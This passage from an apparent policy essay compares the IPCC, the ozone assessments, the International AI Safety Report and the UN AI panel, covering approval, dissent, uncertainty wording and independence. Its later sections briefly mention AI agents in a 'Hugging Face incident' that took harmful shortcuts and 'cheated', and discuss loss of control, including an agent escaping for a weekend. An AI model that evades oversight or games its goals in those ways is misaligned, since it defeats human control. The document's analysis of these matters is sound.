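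Delegates first comment on a passage in the full meeting, and the authors propose changes. If a few delegations are still unhappy, they meet the authors in an informal "huddle". Larger disputes go to a contact group, which a delegate from a richer country and a delegate from a poorer one chair together. De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that a passage is approved once nobody else asks to speak. The authors are responsible for checking that each change still fits the underlying report.

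The draft of the best-known sentence read "human influence has warmed the climate system". Luxembourg, supported by several European and Caribbean countries, wanted it to say that the observed warming "is unequivocally caused by human influence". Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed this. The authors then proposed saying it was unequivocal that human influence had warmed the climate system, and in further talks "climate system" was changed to "atmosphere, ocean, and land". Saudi Arabia still objected to "unequivocally". Valérie Masson-Delmotte, the climate scientist who co-chaired the working group, replied that this was a statement of fact, and the other authors agreed. Saudi Arabia accepted the sentence after a small edit.

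The approved sentence expresses more certainty than the draft, but it is weaker than Luxembourg wanted because it omits how much of the warming people caused.

The authors also turned down requests, including some for stronger wording. India wanted to call human influence the "sole" driver of sea-level rise, but the authors kept "very likely the main driver". Germany asked why it was only "virtually certain", and not a plain fact, that land would go on warming more than the ocean. The authors answered that natural variability could hide the difference for a while, and they kept the wording. O'Reilly reports that German delegates made such requests several times, while Saudi delegates kept asking for calibrated terms and numbers. She thinks the Saudi requests served partly to slow the meeting and raise doubts, but some of them improved the text. After Saudi Arabia called "unprecedented" vague,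 the summary described carbon dioxide levels as higher than at any time in at least two million years.

Other changes had more to do with diplomacy. The message of one figure was originally that future emissions determine future warming, "with CO2 emissions dominating". In the approved version, "past and future" carbon dioxide emissions dominate total warming. Both versions are accurate, but the first drew attention to countries whose emissions are still growing, while the approved one means the older industrial countries share the blame.

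The witness can therefore tell the committee that governments asked for "unequivocally" and that the authors agreed because they thought the evidence supported it. The record does not show how much pressure the authors felt, but they were evidently able to refuse.

Some governments have more influence than others. Hannah Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, counted interventions during the approval of that cycle's three main reports. The European Union and its members made 24% of them, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%. Many countries send a single delegate, who cannot be in two contact groups at once. Of the 195 governments that approve a summary, perhaps 30 do most of the editing.

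### What governments removed in 2014

The approval of the 2014 summary on cutting emissions went much worse for the authors. The draft included figures that grouped countries by income and showed that emissions from upper-middle-income countries had risen sharply in the previous decade. Governments were about to negotiate the Paris Agreement, and the existing climate treaty divided the world only into developed and developing countries. A chart with four income groups could have been used to argue for asking more of countries such as China and Brazil.

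The philosopher John Broome, one of the report's authors, was present, and in *A philosopher at the IPCC* (2014) he describes how a coalition led by Saudi Arabia insisted on deleting the figures. Other countries objected but could not keep them, because everything in the summary needs consensus. The authors then asked for a reference to the figures in the full report, which Saudi Arabia also opposed. The Netherlands unsuccessfully suggested a footnote recording its objection to the deletion. At about half past four in the morning Saudi Arabia prevailed, and the summary lost every reference to parts of the report that mentioned income groups.

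The section on international cooperation also fared badly. Robert Stavins, the Harvard economist who had led the drafting, had about two hours with a contact group that started at eleven at night. In *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, Stavins (2014) estimates that governments removed almost 75% of the text. Many of the delegates were also climate negotiators, so they were editing an assessment of their own work. Stavins blamed this conflict of interest rather than any individual or country.

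The co-chairs' reply, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014), pointed out that the authors had agreed to the final text and that the deletions did not affect the full report or its longer Technical Summary. Stavins and Broome both accept this, but Broome adds that governments prevented the Summary for Policymakers from giving a complete picture.

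Some of the authors published the deleted figures in *Science* that July, and the publicity probably brought the figures more readers than the summary would have. A witness can still cite them from the Technical Summary, though without claiming that governments approved them. *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report* (Raman, 2014) lists twelve countries, including India and Saudi Arabia, that also put reservations about the full report on record.

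### How the ozone panel finishes its summary

Governments do not approve the ozone assessments line by line. According to Our World in Data (2023), several reviewers read each chapter, then a panel meets for a week to agree on the chapters' conclusions and finalise the executive summary. In 2026 the panel met in Geneva in July, and NOAA's timetable lists no government approval after that meeting.

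Governments have some presence. NOAA's *Authors, Contributors, and Reviewers* lists those who attended the equivalent meeting in 2002. Most were scientists from universities and research laboratories, but some came from the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency. They attended as experts and reviewers and had no national veto over individual sentences.

This freedom was useful when emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, rose unexpectedly after 2012. The scientific panel reported that a substantial part of the increase came from eastern China, and China did not have to approve the sentence. It would have been hard to get governments to approve a similar statement in Berlin.

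However, the IPCC could not simply copy the procedure. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had promised in the treaty to base their reviews on the panels' findings, and they use separate meetings to argue about what to do. Climate negotiators have far more money at stake and have never agreed on how to divide the work. They could more easily ignore an unapproved summary.

### What approval buys and what it costs

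Governments find it harder to disown a report they have approved. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, reminded attendees at a UN summit in 2009 that their own governments had approved the latest report and so had "full ownership" of it. De Pryck notes that campaigners now take advantage of this by using the IPCC's summaries as evidence in court.

Approval does not bind governments. In 2018 the first Trump administration approved the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming but had the minutes record that approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to let a climate conference "welcome" the same report. A witness can say that governments approved a summary's wording, but not that they believe it or will act on it.

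Contributors to the 2014 report disagreed about whether government approval was worth the trouble. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Political implications of data presentation*, warned that shielding the summary from governments would probably make it less relevant to policy. They regard approval as "precisely what makes the IPCC distinct from any number of technical reports" (quoted in Pidcock 2014, *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary*), but they want scientists and officials to talk earlier. David Victor, another contributor, doubts this would have helped. He told Howard (2014), in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*, that almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts had hinted at the fight over country groups. Victor seems right about Berlin, since delegates have little reason to reveal their objections before the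 final night. Dubash and colleagues are probably right that a summary without government approval would be less relevant to policy, because the full report is not approved line by line and few politicians quote it.

Approval also leads to omissions that nobody can measure from the final text and that, unlike a deletion in Berlin, nobody witnesses. Authors know which findings will cause trouble, and O'Reilly reports from earlier interviews that some leave them out of the draft summary to avoid a fight.

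In principle, one government cannot block a sentence, because the chairs can override an objection from one or a few countries and record it in a footnote. The IPCC's spokesman told reporters in 2018 that governments rarely want their name "on the bottom of the page with an asterisk" (NDTV).

The threat of a footnote worked in Madrid in 1995, when governments were approving the finding of a "discernible human influence" on climate. The Saudi delegate, Mohammad Al-Sabban, attacked wording that a contact group had settled in his absence. Ben Santer, who had led the chapter on attribution, lost his temper, and Al-Sabban told him that an author's job was to serve governments, "not to have an independent opinion". No other country supported Al-Sabban, and according to Hughes, he withdrew the objection rather than appear alone in a footnote. The same threat didn't work in Berlin because Saudi Arabia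 had allies there.

### The chapter that changed after Madrid

After the Madrid meeting, Santer revised his chapter in response to comments from governments and reviewers. When the report appeared in June 1996, Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, accused him in the Wall Street Journal of corrupting peer review. At the time, Seitz chaired the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank with which Sallie Baliunas, who had testified on ozone the year before, was also affiliated. He had compared the published chapter with the version governments accepted in Madrid and found several sceptical passages missing, including a statement that no study had positively attributed any of the observed change to human causes. An industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, called the changes "scientific cleansing".

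Santer and about 40 other scientists replied that reviewers had asked for the revisions and that the rules required authors to respond. Part of the missing material came from a concluding section, cut because no other chapter had one. Roughly a fifth of the published chapter still discussed uncertainties. The IPCC's leaders supported Santer.

Paul Edwards, a historian of science, and Stephen Schneider, a climatologist, later examined the affair and concluded that Santer had broken no rule, but that the rules were unclear about when authors had to stop changing a chapter. Schneider was an IPCC author and had been in Madrid, so he was hardly neutral, but the finding about the rules was a criticism of his own side. The IPCC soon added review editors, who check how authors respond to comments.

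Santer's own team, not dissenters, had written the caveats he removed, so the affair is weak evidence that the IPCC silences critics. It is better evidence that authors should not make unexplained changes after a vote, even when the changes are justified. In 2021 governments had a separate document listing the changes that would bring the chapters into line with the summary, and anyone who suspects a repeat of 1996 can now read it.

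### Landsea, Tol and Curry

Chris Landsea, a hurricane researcher at NOAA, had contributed to two IPCC reports and was due to write about Atlantic hurricanes for the 2007 report. In October 2004 Kevin Trenberth, who was leading the chapter Landsea was to contribute to, spoke at a press conference that linked global warming to more intense hurricane activity. Landsea knew of no research showing such a link in the hurricane record and complained to the IPCC. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair, answered that Trenberth had spoken as an individual. Landsea resigned in January 2005 with an open letter saying that preconceived agendas were driving the process. Trenberth maintained that warmer seas and moister air were bound to affect hurricanes, even if the records were too poor to show a trend.

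Both men had a point. Scientists keep the right to an opinion when they join an assessment, but reporters introduce them as IPCC authors, so the audience cannot easily tell which statements are the panel's. Bengio's comments on the Hugging Face incident raise the same problem.

The later reports suggest that Landsea's departure did not keep his view out of the IPCC's assessments. In 2007 the IPCC judged it more likely than not that people had contributed to a trend towards intense hurricanes. In 2013 it lowered this to low confidence, which was much closer to Landsea's position. The 2021 summary found that the share of major storms had likely grown over four decades, but it had low confidence in any long-term trend in the total number of storms, the statement a sceptic about hurricane trends would most want to quote. Saudi Arabia questioned whether a low-confidence statement belonged in the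 summary at all. Bansard and colleagues report that Masson-Delmotte, an IPCC co-chair, insisted on keeping it because people often misunderstand which aspects of hurricanes are changing.

Richard Tol withdrew in 2014 over the emphasis of the summary on climate impacts. He told reporters that an early draft had presented the risks as manageable with adaptation and sensible development, and that later drafts were about the "four horsemen of the apocalypse". His colleagues answered that the summary covered adaptation at length and reflected the judgement of the whole author team. Tol remained a leader of the chapter on economic sectors, and the summary kept the chapter's main conclusion that, for most sectors, changes in population, income and technology will matter more than climate change. Someone who wants to argue that people exaggerate the economic damage can therefore quote the summary,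 even though Tol refused to sign it.

Judith Curry's criticism would apply even if every author behaved perfectly. In papers with Peter Webster from 2011 onwards, she argued that a body with a mandate to find consensus will find it. Scientists who are unsure about a question outside their speciality rely on the panel's conclusion, and others then count them as further support for it. She also thought that the IPCC had underestimated natural variability and used circular reasoning about the causes of warming. She followed the 2014 disputes closely, and *Stavins and Tol on IPCC WG3* (Curry 2014) reproduced parts of Stavins's letter.

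Gabriele Hegerl and three other IPCC authors replied in the same journal. They denied that the reasoning was circular, because attribution studies compare the pattern of warming in space and time with the patterns that different causes would produce. They added that the IPCC authors had chosen a lower likelihood than the statistics alone supported, to allow for errors in the models. This is a good answer on attribution. It does not resolve the concern about counting the same evidence several times, but several independent lines of evidence support the human cause of warming.

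### The rule on differing views

The IPCC has had a rule about disagreement almost from the start. Hughes quotes the 1991 version, which says that if a meeting cannot reach consensus, "differing views shall be explained, and, upon request, recorded". Under the current rules, scientific disagreements go in the report and disagreements about policy or procedure go in the minutes. Lead authors are also instructed to identify competing views that have significant scientific support and to give the arguments for them. Review editors must make sure that the text reflects genuine controversies.

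The weakness of this standard is that the authors decide which views are "significant", and they may be parties to the dispute. In its 2010 review, the InterAcademy Council warned that authors could give too much weight to their own views, which it called confirmation bias. It had heard that chapters did not always cite alternatives their lead authors disagreed with. It recommended that lead authors document that they had considered a range of views, and that review editors use their authority more fully. It also suggested that governments send written comments before the approval meetings to shorten them.

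The IPCC agreed that authors must handle the full range of views, but replied that its procedures already required this. The procedures did require it, but the reply did not really address the council's complaint that authors did not always follow them.

### Excluded, lost or outweighed

People who accuse the IPCC of suppressing dissent may be making any of three complaints, each of which would need different evidence. They may mean that it excludes critics and their papers, or that it includes critics' views in a chapter but omits them from the summary. Sometimes they mean only that it considered those views and rejected them, which is not suppression if the views got a fair hearing.

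To show that the IPCC excluded dissent, a critic would need relevant, peer-reviewed papers that a chapter ignored, review comments that authors left unanswered, or qualified nominees whom the IPCC turned down because of their opinions. The IPCC publishes its drafts, the comments and the authors' responses, so outsiders can check the first two. The third is harder to check because nobody publishes the reasons for rejecting nominees.

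The most damaging evidence of an attempt to exclude dissenting work is a 2004 email that hackers made public in 2009. In it, Phil Jones, a climatologist at the University of East Anglia who led the 2007 chapter on observations with Trenberth, promised a colleague that he and Trenberth would keep two sceptical papers out of the report "somehow". In one of the papers, Ross McKitrick and Patrick Michaels argued that economic development around weather stations explained part of the measured warming on land. The early drafts omitted the paper, and McKitrick, a reviewer, protested. The final chapter discussed the paper and dismissed it.

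In 2010 an inquiry led by Muir Russell, a former civil servant, cleared Jones of misusing the process, partly because he was one of a large group and could not decide the wording alone. There was a real intention to exclude the paper, and it was discussed only because a reviewer persisted. McKitrick also complained that the chapter cited no study to support its main reason for rejecting his result. If that is true, the authors may have broken their own rule about giving the arguments, even if they were right about the climate.

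Comparing the chapter with the summary can show that a view got lost. The clearest case is the Berlin meeting, where the authors as a group supported the figures that were deleted. Governments suppressed the majority opinion that night, which is not what people usually mean when they complain about consensus. Tol's complaint about tone is harder to test. Independent readers would have to judge whether the summary was more alarming than the chapters behind it, ideally without knowing which text was which.

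A chapter gives a dissenting view a fair hearing if it states the view properly and explains what is wrong with it. Later research can show whether the chapter's judgment was sound. John Christy was a lead author of the IPCC's 2001 report, which discussed at length why his satellite record showed less warming than thermometers on the ground. In 2005 other researchers found that he and Roy Spencer had wrongly corrected for the drift of the satellites' orbits. Christy and Spencer accepted the finding, and fixing the error raised their estimate of the warming by about 40%. Much of the disagreement had come from this error. The IPCC had included Christy and his data, and was right not to let them outweigh the other evidence.

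### Other ways to report disagreement

In 2007 Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues published *The Limits of Consensus* in *Science*. They thought the IPCC had needed consensus in its early years to establish that climate change was a real problem, but that by 2007 its credibility was secure and legislators needed to hear about extreme possibilities that a consensus might leave out. Their main example was the treatment of ice sheets in that year's IPCC sea-level projections. Among other things, they wanted assessments to report the spread of expert judgement where models were inadequate.

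A simple example shows what a single agreed number can hide. Suppose that half of a team expects the sea to rise by 0.5 m and the other half by 1.0 m, and each expert's own uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The uncertainty of the whole team combines the uncertainty within each view with the distance between the views:

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_{\text{within}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{between}}^2 = 0.1^2 + 0.25^2 .$$

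The average is 0.75 m, which nobody on the team considers the most probable value. The standard deviation is about 0.27 m, nearly three times what any individual expert would give. A planner would be better off knowing that the experts are split into two camps and why they disagree.

Researchers can collect such judgements in separate interviews, so that experts do not influence one another. Granger Morgan and David Keith did this with 16 leading American climate scientists in 1995. Fifteen gave broadly similar estimates of climate sensitivity, mostly between 2 and 4°C. One expected only about 0.3°C and was very sure of it. A consensus report would have left out that view, which the interviews recorded as one opinion in 16.

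The number of experts who hold a view depends on whom the researchers invite, so one expert in 16 holding it does not mean it has a one-in-16 probability of being right. Structured surveys of experts are most useful where the evidence is thin, and the IPCC has moved towards using them. Its 2021 summary drew partly on one such survey, of ice-sheet experts, when it warned that a sea-level rise approaching 2 m by 2100 was possible.

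Minority statements are simpler. The US National Academies let committee members publish a dissent in the report. In 2002 a committee asked by Congress to study fuel-economy standards concluded that lighter cars had probably led to between 1,300 and 2,600 additional deaths in 1993. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, disagreed and explained why in an appendix. Congress could see which finding they disputed and that they accepted most of the rest. But an opponent can quote the appendix without mentioning the majority, and even a small dissent can make an audience doubt the whole report. The IPCC lets a country put its name to an objection but doesn't let an author do the same, so Tol and Landsea had no option but to leave.

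The most far-reaching way to give dissent a hearing is to set up opposing teams. In 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, wanted a "red team" of critics to attack the mainstream account of climate change and a "blue team" to defend it. The White House stopped the plan. The American Physical Society had tried something similar in January 2014, when it was revising its statement on climate change. Steven Koonin chaired a day-long discussion in which physicists questioned three mainstream scientists, including Santer, and three critics, Christy, Curry and Richard Lindzen. The society published the full transcript, which runs to more than 500 pages and is a good guide to what the two groups disagreed about.

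The exercise settled little. Koonin left convinced that the science was less certain than people claimed, while the society affirmed in its 2015 statement that human influence increasingly dominated the warming since the mid-twentieth century. Setting three experts against three, like a hearing, also misrepresents how opinion in the field divides. Opposing teams are probably most useful for finding mistakes before a report is finished, with somebody else judging the result. For its 2025 review, the Energy Department had critics write the report and left the defence to volunteers.

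## How the AI reports are made and what they let a witness say

No government approves the wording of the International AI Safety Report or of anything the UN AI panel publishes. A witness who cites them therefore won't have to explain what government delegates removed from the text, but also can't say that governments accepted it, which is the main thing approval gives an IPCC summary. The procedures and disclaimers printed in each report determine what a witness can claim about it.

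### Writers, advisers and reviewers of the safety report

The series began in May 2024 with an interim report that about 75 experts produced for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), credits 96 experts. Yearly reports soon seemed too infrequent, so the team added two short "key updates" in 2025, one on new capabilities in October and one on safeguards in November. The November update, also titled *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came from the same secretariat as the full editions. The second full edition followed in February 2026, in time for a summit in India.

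Bengio, two lead writers and a team of chapter leads and writers produced the second edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to the advisory panel of nominees, to a group of senior researchers, and to companies and civil society organisations. The writers took up comments "where appropriate", so nobody outside the team could insist on a change.

Bengio and colleagues state that the advisory panel "provided technical feedback only". Its members also come from different kinds of institutions. In the first edition, the United States' nominee worked at the Department of Commerce, Australia's at a university and Japan's at Sony. A professor's comment does not represent the opinion of the ministry that nominated them.

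The first edition lists nominees of 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The second lists nominees of the same organisations and countries, except the United States. Many Americans still worked on that edition, including writers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton. An American witness can truthfully mention them, but should not suggest that the US government had a nominee on its published list.

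Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is sensible because companies can correct mistakes about their own systems, but it also lets an opponent ask what changes OpenAI, for example, requested. The IPCC publishes its review comments and the authors' replies. The safety report's account of its process mentions no such release, so a witness probably couldn't answer.

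Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The others work at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The British government also owns the report's copyright. Bengio wrote in 2025 that the government had agreed to the scientists' complete independence, and there is no sign that it interfered. Still, a witness who calls the report "international" may have to answer the objection that most of its secretariat works for the British government.

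The 2026 edition is narrower: it concentrates on "emerging risks", which appear at the frontier of what AI can do, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues wanted to complement the UN panel rather than duplicate it. A witness on biased hiring software therefore has to use the 2025 edition or the UN report.

Both editions carry a disclaimer. The 2025 version stated that the report did not represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any supporting government. Read literally, this means that none of them agreed with the report. The 2026 version says that the text does not "necessarily" represent their views, which is closer to what the writers must have meant, that no contributor has to agree with every sentence. The chair has ultimate responsibility for both editions.

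### The UN panel and its "broad consensus"

The General Assembly created the UN panel without a vote, through resolution 79/325, but appointed its 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against the appointments, and its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two of the members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are American. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government.

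The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in the three months after its first meeting, during which it met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report describes wider consultation with outside experts as a later step and mentions no external review of the draft. The 2026 ozone assessment went through two rounds of external review.

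The haste led to some inconsistencies. According to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945. The chapter on the economy gives the figure as roughly 60%, counts from 1940, and limits the claim to the United States. These differences are minor, but a hostile member of Congress could exploit them, so a witness should take figures from the chapters.

The report represents "a broad consensus among its members", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The panel calls the agreement broad "but not unilateral", presumably meaning not unanimous. Readers can't tell from the text which members disagreed, or about what.

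The panel does report disagreement in the research. On economic growth, it cites forecasts ranging from less than 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if machines take over all work. It also contrasts American data, in which young workers in jobs exposed to AI have fared worse, with Danish data that show almost no effect. This is more useful to a legislator than an average would be, but it doesn't show whether the panel's 40 members disagree with one another.

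The resolution limits the panel to non-military AI, which the panel takes to exclude autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. A witness before an armed services committee will therefore find little to cite, but the omission doesn't mean the panel judged the danger to be small.

The resolution also requires reports to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but the panel sometimes strays from this. It writes that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and calls a UN-based platform a promising place for governments, scientists and developers to talk. These may be good ideas, but an opponent can fairly object that the panel is recommending policy, and that a UN panel is not fully disinterested when it recommends a UN platform.

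The panel has listed the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance and the use of AI in courts and financial markets as possible subjects for its thematic briefs. The first brief instead dealt with the Hugging Face incident. The second covers what countries need to benefit from AI. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* dates it to 20 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel found that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own, and that they need data, skills and institutions whichever they choose. The second brief appeared just before an AI safety summit in Barbados.

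### Four procedures side by side

| | IPCC | Ozone assessments | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Assess climate research for member governments | Assess ozone science for the treaty's parties | Assess what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and safeguards | Assess opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| **Authors** | Hundreds of scientists, mostly government nominees | Hundreds of scientists under four co-chairs | More than 30 writers under one chair | 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed |
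| **Government role** | Approve summaries line by line | Receive the finished report | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Appoint members but do not approve findings |
| **Disagreement** | Authors describe significant competing views; countries can record objections | Experts settle the text at a meeting | Authors describe open questions; no contributor has to share every view | "Broad consensus"; no member has to endorse every point |
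| **Uncertainty wording** | Defined scales for likelihood and confidence | Mostly ranges and conditions | Ordinary words, with some scenarios and forecasts | Ordinary words, with a list of evidence gaps |
| **Frequency** | Every five to seven years, plus special reports | Every four years | About once a year, plus key updates | Once a year, plus thematic briefs |
| **Treaty link** | Informs the climate treaties | The Montreal Protocol requires it | None | None; informs a UN dialogue |

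The AI bodies formally resemble the ozone panels more than the IPCC, because experts have the final say over their reports. But the ozone arrangement worked because the treaty parties promised to base their reviews of controls on the panels' findings, and no government has promised to do anything in response to an AI report. The closest equivalent is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has no controls to review. It next meets in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

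### No scale behind the words

The UN panel's preliminary report defines no scale for likelihood or confidence. Neither edition of the safety report defines such a scale in the introductory pages on its scope and process, or lists a section on one in its table of contents. A witness should therefore read "likely" in an AI report in its ordinary sense.

This matters most for the gravest findings. The UN panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In ordinary English, "may" can mean a 2% chance or a 60% chance. The September brief also doesn't estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page introducing it, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

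One section of the preliminary report serves as a crude substitute for a confidence scale. It covers subjects about which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy, and how well governance measures work. A witness should read this section before quoting the report, because quoting only the summary will make the panel sound surer than it is. In the summary, for example, the panel warns that AI may help novices misuse biotechnology. In the section on gaps, it accepts that AI is lowering the expertise needed for bioengineered agents, but calls the actual extent of the risk poorly understood.

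### Grading one forecast by IPCC rules

Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. Shortages of data or energy might slow it, and AI that speeds up AI research might accelerate it. This warns a legislator not to plan for only one future. It is also almost impossible to prove wrong, because the three outcomes cover nearly everything that could happen:

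$$P(\text{slow}) + P(\text{continue}) + P(\text{accelerate}) \approx 1.$$

"Plausible" adds only that none of the three probabilities is close to zero.

An IPCC team would first have to define the outcomes, and even "current rates" is hard to define. One common measure is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete. The UN panel reproduces a chart in which this length doubled every 6.6 months on the longer trend and has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024. If the half-hour tasks in the February 2026 report lengthen at the slower rate for 58 months, to the end of 2030, they reach about 220 hours ($0.5 \times 2^{58/6.6}$), or five and a half working weeks. At the faster rate they reach about 3,100 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. Either could count as "continuing at current rates", but the faster rate would also count as acceleration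 when measured against the longer trend. The team would need to choose a measure, a baseline and two boundaries before it could give a meaningful probability.

The next step is to rate the evidence and the agreement. Tests of AI systems and investment figures are good evidence that progress has been fast, but the claim that it will stay fast is an extrapolation, so "medium evidence" seems fair. Agreement is probably low, since the experts behind the 2025 edition wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The IPCC's guidance note has no specific rule for medium evidence and low agreement, but it calls for high confidence before authors attach a likelihood to a well-defined event. A careful team might therefore publish the two ratings without a likelihood.

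It could go further with a formal survey of experts, which the IPCC accepts as a basis for probabilities. The safety report's authors already drew on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such a survey gave these results:

| Outcome by 2030 | Probability | IPCC term |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 20% | Unlikely |
| Progress continues | 45% | About as likely as not |
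| Progress accelerates | 35% | About as likely as not |
| Progress continues or accelerates | 80% | Likely |

None of the three outcomes is "likely" on its own, but it is "likely" that progress will not slow, and a legislator could use that statement. The authors would also have to state what the forecast assumes about policy, as the IPCC does with emissions, because a moratorium would slow progress just as a shortage of electricity would.

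The authors could reply that numbers for such ill-defined outcomes would be false precision, and the IPCC removed the numbers from its confidence scale in 2010 partly for that reason. But giving numbers would have forced them to state which rate they meant. Readers in 2031 could then have checked whether they were right, which the current wording prevents because it is consistent with any outcome.

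### How independent the two bodies are of each other

The two international panels share people, which weakens any claim by a witness that they reached the same conclusion separately. Bengio helps to lead both, sharing the UN post with the journalist Maria Ressa. At least four other members of the UN panel have worked on the safety report: Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir as senior advisers, Hoda Heidari as a writer, and Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the safety report's advisory panel in 2025.

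The overlap of five members out of 40 is modest, and most of the UN panel had no published role in either edition. The shared sources are a bigger problem. The UN panel cites the 2026 safety report at least seven times, including for the claim that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act before the evidence is in or wait until it may be too late. The UN panel credits the safety report for this idea, so a witness who presents it as the conclusion of two panels is counting one argument twice.

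The formula for averaging correlated estimates gives a rough measure of how much correlated errors reduce the value of a second report. Two reports whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ are equivalent to $2/(1+\rho)$ independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.6, which is only a guess, the second report adds a quarter of what an independent one would.

The two bodies may mean different things by the same term. Under the safety report's definition, a loss of control occurs only if there is no clear way to regain it. In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used the term for situations where humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. An agent that escaped for a weekend, with a clear way to regain control, could meet the UN panel's definition but not the safety report's. A witness should give the definition along with the finding.

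The independence of both bodies is limited by where their evidence comes from. The UN panel's account of AI finding decades-old software flaws relies largely on publications by Anthropic, which built the model, and Mozilla, which fixed some of the flaws. The panel complains that developers design most of the safety tests and choose what data to share with government experts. Climate scientists, by contrast, do not depend on oil companies for temperature readings.

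Bengio's own advocacy makes it even harder to keep the sources separate. On 23 September 2026, two days after the panel published its first brief, he told members of the UN Security Council that they faced an "unprecedented threat" and that AI companies had no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licensing of frontier AI. The brief contains no recommendations, and the safety report recommends no policies, so anyone who supports licensing can quote Bengio, but neither panel, in support.

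### What critics object to

The sharpest published criticism of the UN panel is that it excuses companies from responsibility. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the agents in the Hugging Face incident did what OpenAI had built them to do. They contend that a system will take harmful shortcuts if it has a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. In their view, the panel's brief treated a failure of secure design and oversight as a mystery about the model, and the panel looked for technical fixes where ordinary liability would be enough. Dignum's criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility to the UN, since she served on the advisory body that proposed a panel of this kind.

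Part of the complaint is unfair. In its press release, the panel called the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson". In its brief, it discusses liability, including the difficulty of proving causation, and warns readers that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour. But Tucker and colleagues found that the panel didn't always follow its own warning, as when it wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group. A witness who repeats that line is likely to be questioned at length about whether software can be willing. The witness could much more easily defend the panel's account of what the agents did.

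Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's statement that there is no reliable estimate of the likelihood of human marginalisation or extinction. They think it presents a contested story as a neutral starting point. This criticism seems too harsh, because the panel reported that some experts find these outcomes plausible while others dismiss them, and it is hard to see what else it could honestly have said. But they are right that a legislature can hold a company liable for a break-in without taking a view on extinction.

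Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the preliminary report's definition of AI for leaving out people. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", while the panel's describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention people. Salvaggio expects this omission to carry over into policy. He acknowledges that the panel elsewhere blames harm on decisions about design and deployment, and the panel also notes that private firms decide on safeguards and release. The definition is still a poor one to copy into a bill, because a law has to name somebody who can comply with it.

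In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. The preliminary report's acknowledgements list the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one private donor, the Omidyar Network Fund. A tie to a donor does not show that anyone changed a finding, and the panel's warnings about AI companies are unflattering. A witness should still know this list, because a committee member may have it.

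### Should there be an "IPCC for AI"?

People were asking for an AI equivalent of the IPCC well before either body existed. In 2018 France and Canada announced an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. The United States resisted, and the plan was scaled back to the Global Partnership on AI, a looser forum for joint projects. In 2023 Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues called in *Nature* for an IPCC-like body on digital technology. Later that year Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran an AI company, and Eric Schmidt argued in the *Financial Times* for a similar body on AI.

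Supporters want governments to start negotiations with a shared set of facts. In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke points to climate change and biodiversity as fields where scientific assessment has spurred collective action. Countries with the fewest experts would benefit most. Unlike the United States and China, most countries cannot commission their own studies. The UN panel reports that most countries cannot assess the most capable models themselves, and it cites a finding that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

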